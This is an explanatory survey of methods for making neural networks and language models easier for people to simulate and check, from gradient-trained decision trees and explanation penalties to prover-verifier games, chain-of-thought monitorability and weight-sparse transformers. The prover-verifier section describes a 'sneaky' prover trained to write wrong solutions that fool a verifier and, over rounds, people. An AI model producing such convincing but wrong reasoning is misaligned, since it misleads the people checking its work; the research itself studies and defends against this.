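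In one survey, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one that the model had misclassified. They picked correctly in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's steps and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better. But random picking would give about 200, so the tree's steps helped only a little, and the saliency maps apparently misled people. (The survey hid the tree's last step, where about 37% of its errors occur.)

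In another survey, people classified very blurred images with help from both models, whose predictions always differed. People chose the tree version's answer in 52% of responses and the ordinary network's in 28%. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but the extra trust was unwarranted because each model was right 30% of the time.

Instead of a neural network, *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) trains an ordinary decision tree by gradient descent. It starts with a full tree of fixed depth, in which every node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. During prediction, each node tests only its highest-scoring feature and sends the input down one branch.

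These all-or-nothing choices have no useful gradient, for the same reason that the APL has none. Marton and colleagues get around this with the straight-through operator. For example, a node might compute a smooth value of 0.6 and round it to 1 to make the prediction. The gradient calculation skips the rounding and treats the node as if it had used 0.6.

GradTree produces a single tree that makes the predictions itself, so fidelity isn't an issue. On 22 yes-or-no datasets, GradTree had the best score of five methods on 13, and the standard greedy algorithm had the best score on six. On 14 datasets with more classes, the greedy algorithm scored best on eight and GradTree on five. GradTree also did better than an optimal-tree method, but that method could only handle trees up to four levels deep and needed its numerical features cut into five bins.

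GradTree's trees are not especially small. After pruning, they were smaller on average than the greedy trees on the yes-or-no datasets (54 compared with 67) but larger on the others (86 compared with 76). Adding a path-length penalty would not be straightforward, because every input passes through the same number of tests during training. Paths get shorter only afterwards, when pruning removes the branches that no training example reaches. Marton and colleagues suggest learning which nodes to prune during training.

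*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, extends GradTree to GRANDE, which combines many trees to improve accuracy. The thesis describes the change as a trade-off between performance and interpretability. To simulate GRANDE, a person would have to follow every tree and combine the results.

### Penalties on explanations

In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) penalize a network when a simple explanation of it fits badly. For each training example, they sample points nearby, run the network on them and fit a linear formula to its outputs. The penalty is the formula's mean squared error. The best-fitting formula changes smoothly with the network's outputs, so training can follow the gradient without a surrogate.

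For example, suppose a network with one input $x$ computes $x^2$, and the points near $x = 1$ are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The best straight line misses the three outputs by 0.08, 0.17 and 0.08, so the penalty is about 0.014. A network that computes $10x$ has no penalty, because a line fits it perfectly.

This idea of simplicity differs from the one in tree regularization. A tree needs many steps to approximate a slanted line that a linear formula describes easily, and no linear formula can fit the jump produced by a single yes-or-no test in a tree. Plumb and colleagues point out that small decision trees are hard to explain with local linear formulas. A researcher therefore has to decide what form of explanation people will read before choosing a penalty.

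With this method, people read one number per feature, which estimates how much the prediction would change if that feature increased. The numbers hold only near one input, so people need a new list for each patient. In a house-price example, the list for the penalized network had 7 nonzero numbers, compared with 11 for the ordinary network.

The penalty lowered accuracy slightly or not at all. On seven datasets, the networks' prediction errors stayed about the same or fell, while the misfit of explanations generated by LIME, a standard explanation tool, fell by 28% to 97%. On a hospital dataset for predicting deaths, the full penalty had no effect on accuracy, but a faster version that varies one random feature at a time lowered it slightly.

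Plumb and colleagues also compared people using penalized and ordinary networks, which the tree regularization papers never did. Participants tried to raise a predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants kept in the analysis needed an average of 8.0 steps with the penalized network and 11.5 with the ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the penalized network's explanations more useful, while 11 preferred the ordinary network's. The results show that people could better anticipate the effect of a change with the penalized network, but the task didn't require them to work out a prediction themselves.

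*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses a network's input gradient to control which features the network relies on. The input gradient lists how quickly the prediction changes as each input feature changes. If someone knows that a feature shouldn't matter, training can push its entry towards zero.

In the pneumonia case, a doctor could mark asthma as a feature that shouldn't lower the predicted risk. Accuracy on the old records would probably fall, but the model would be safer for deciding whom to treat. The network might still pick up the same pattern from a related feature, such as an inhaler prescription. The doctor also has to know about the problem in advance, whereas reading a small tree could reveal it. A network that uses the right features can still be just as hard to simulate.

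### Solutions that people can check

More recent work has pursued the same goal for language models. These models can write out their reasoning, so people can read that text instead of a distilled tree. But training a model only to get right answers can make the text harder to follow.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). As training went on, the model's solutions got longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

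To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
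3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

The sneaky solutions force the verifier to look for real mistakes, so a confident style alone is no longer enough. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

The method kept only half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. This "legibility tax" comes partly from the reward, which gives the same penalty to every solution whose verifier score is no higher than the average for its problem, even if the solution is correct. The prover therefore gains nothing from a correct answer that the verifier can't follow.

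The verifier stands in for a person, much as the APL does in tree regularization. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, and training became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power.

The evidence comes from one set of easy problems with known answers. Training also produced a sneaky prover whose mistakes became harder for people to spot over successive rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. More importantly, checking a solution is different from simulating the model that wrote it. A person can use a legible solution to verify one answer, but she can't learn from it how the model reached that answer or how it would answer the next problem.

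Kim and Lee use two models to avoid most of the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions. They train a solver only for accuracy, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary way. The 22.3% may exaggerate the loss, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

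The translator's answer matches the solver's 99.8% of the time, much higher than the published fidelities of distilled trees. But the translator sees the solver's solution and only has to repeat the answer to agree. Its steps don't have to match the solver's, so they could be a sound argument for an answer that the solver reached in another way.

Later models seem to have a similar problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how useful the written reasoning of 12 models was to weaker models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the questions right but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while models that got 58% and 51% right ranked highly. This comparison also had no human readers, who might find different text useful.

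According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all publish some evidence about legibility, but they define the term differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility from coverage, which means that a person can reach the model's answer by following its text, with no additional reasoning. Text with both properties comes close to meeting Lipton's definition of simulatability for a single answer, provided the model reached its answer that way.

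### Predicting the answer to a new question

A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's next answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. The user would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has given her a wrong idea of the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

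*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a version of the test in which the predictor guesses the model's new answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The difference shows what the explanation adds. Researchers could test tree regularization the same way, by asking doctors to predict the network's answers for new patients before and after they see the tree.

Results for language models are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, using five language models as predictors. Explanations from two models without special training didn't help any of the predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. The paper contrasts this with a positive result from Mayne and colleagues (2026) for models that classify rows of structured data. Medical records often have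 that form, so explanations may work better there.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the two-step test with people as well as with language models, which can bypass the explanation.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training a model by scoring explanations on how well an outside simulator can use them to predict the model's behavior. One of its examples is a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This rule is in effect a decision tree with one test. It is a bad rule, but if the model follows it, an auditor can see at once that the model will refuse some harmless questions and answer some dangerous ones.

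### Language models with few connections

Another approach simplifies the computation itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This method sets the number of zeros directly, whereas an L1 penalty only encourages zeros.

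People then read a circuit, the small part of the model that handles one task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. They removed units by freezing each one at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall loss.

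The circuit for closing a string has nine connections, and a person could follow it by hand. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. The copied signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 words or symbols average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 40 words or symbols, the same two brackets average 0.05, so the model closes only one.

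Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, then confirmed that the full model makes the mistake on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, and it is what an auditor would want from a readable model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this as unsolved.

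Even in these models, people can't yet explain most of the weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules passed this test for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model.

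The fairest comparison is between two other models, one sparse and one ordinary, that have the same design and were trained on the same stories. The rules held up for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% of those in the ordinary one. These rules describe when a weight matters, but a person would need to know more than that to simulate the model.

### From clinical networks to large models

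Large models can also be trained to be easier for people to follow, as in tree regularization. The training still relies on a stand-in for people, such as a path length, a small verifier or the number of connections in a circuit, and finding a good one is still a problem. Kirchner and colleagues, who used a small verifier, at least checked it against human readers.

The surrogate doesn't scale to language models because it grows with the target network, but the methods used on these models don't need one. A verifier reads the model's text, whose length doesn't depend on the number of weights, and the sparsity rule acts directly on the weights. However, neither method measures how many steps a person needs to work out the model's answer, which the APL was meant to measure.

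A tree also needs a small set of possible answers, while a language model can write almost anything. One could still fit a tree to predict something narrow about the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Useful tests for the tree would be harder to find with a language model than with hospital records. In hospital records, inputs such as "age" and "blood pressure" have a meaning before training starts. A language model's inputs are words and pieces of words, and the meaning of each depends on the others. A person could easily check whether the twelfth word is "not", but would learn little about the request from it.

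More useful features may exist inside the model, but researchers have to find and name them first. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of one researcher's work to interpret each circuit, for tasks as simple as closing a quotation. The model in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has units for grammatical patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, but it is too small to represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. A tree built from such features could not yet describe how a large model makes a medical judgement.
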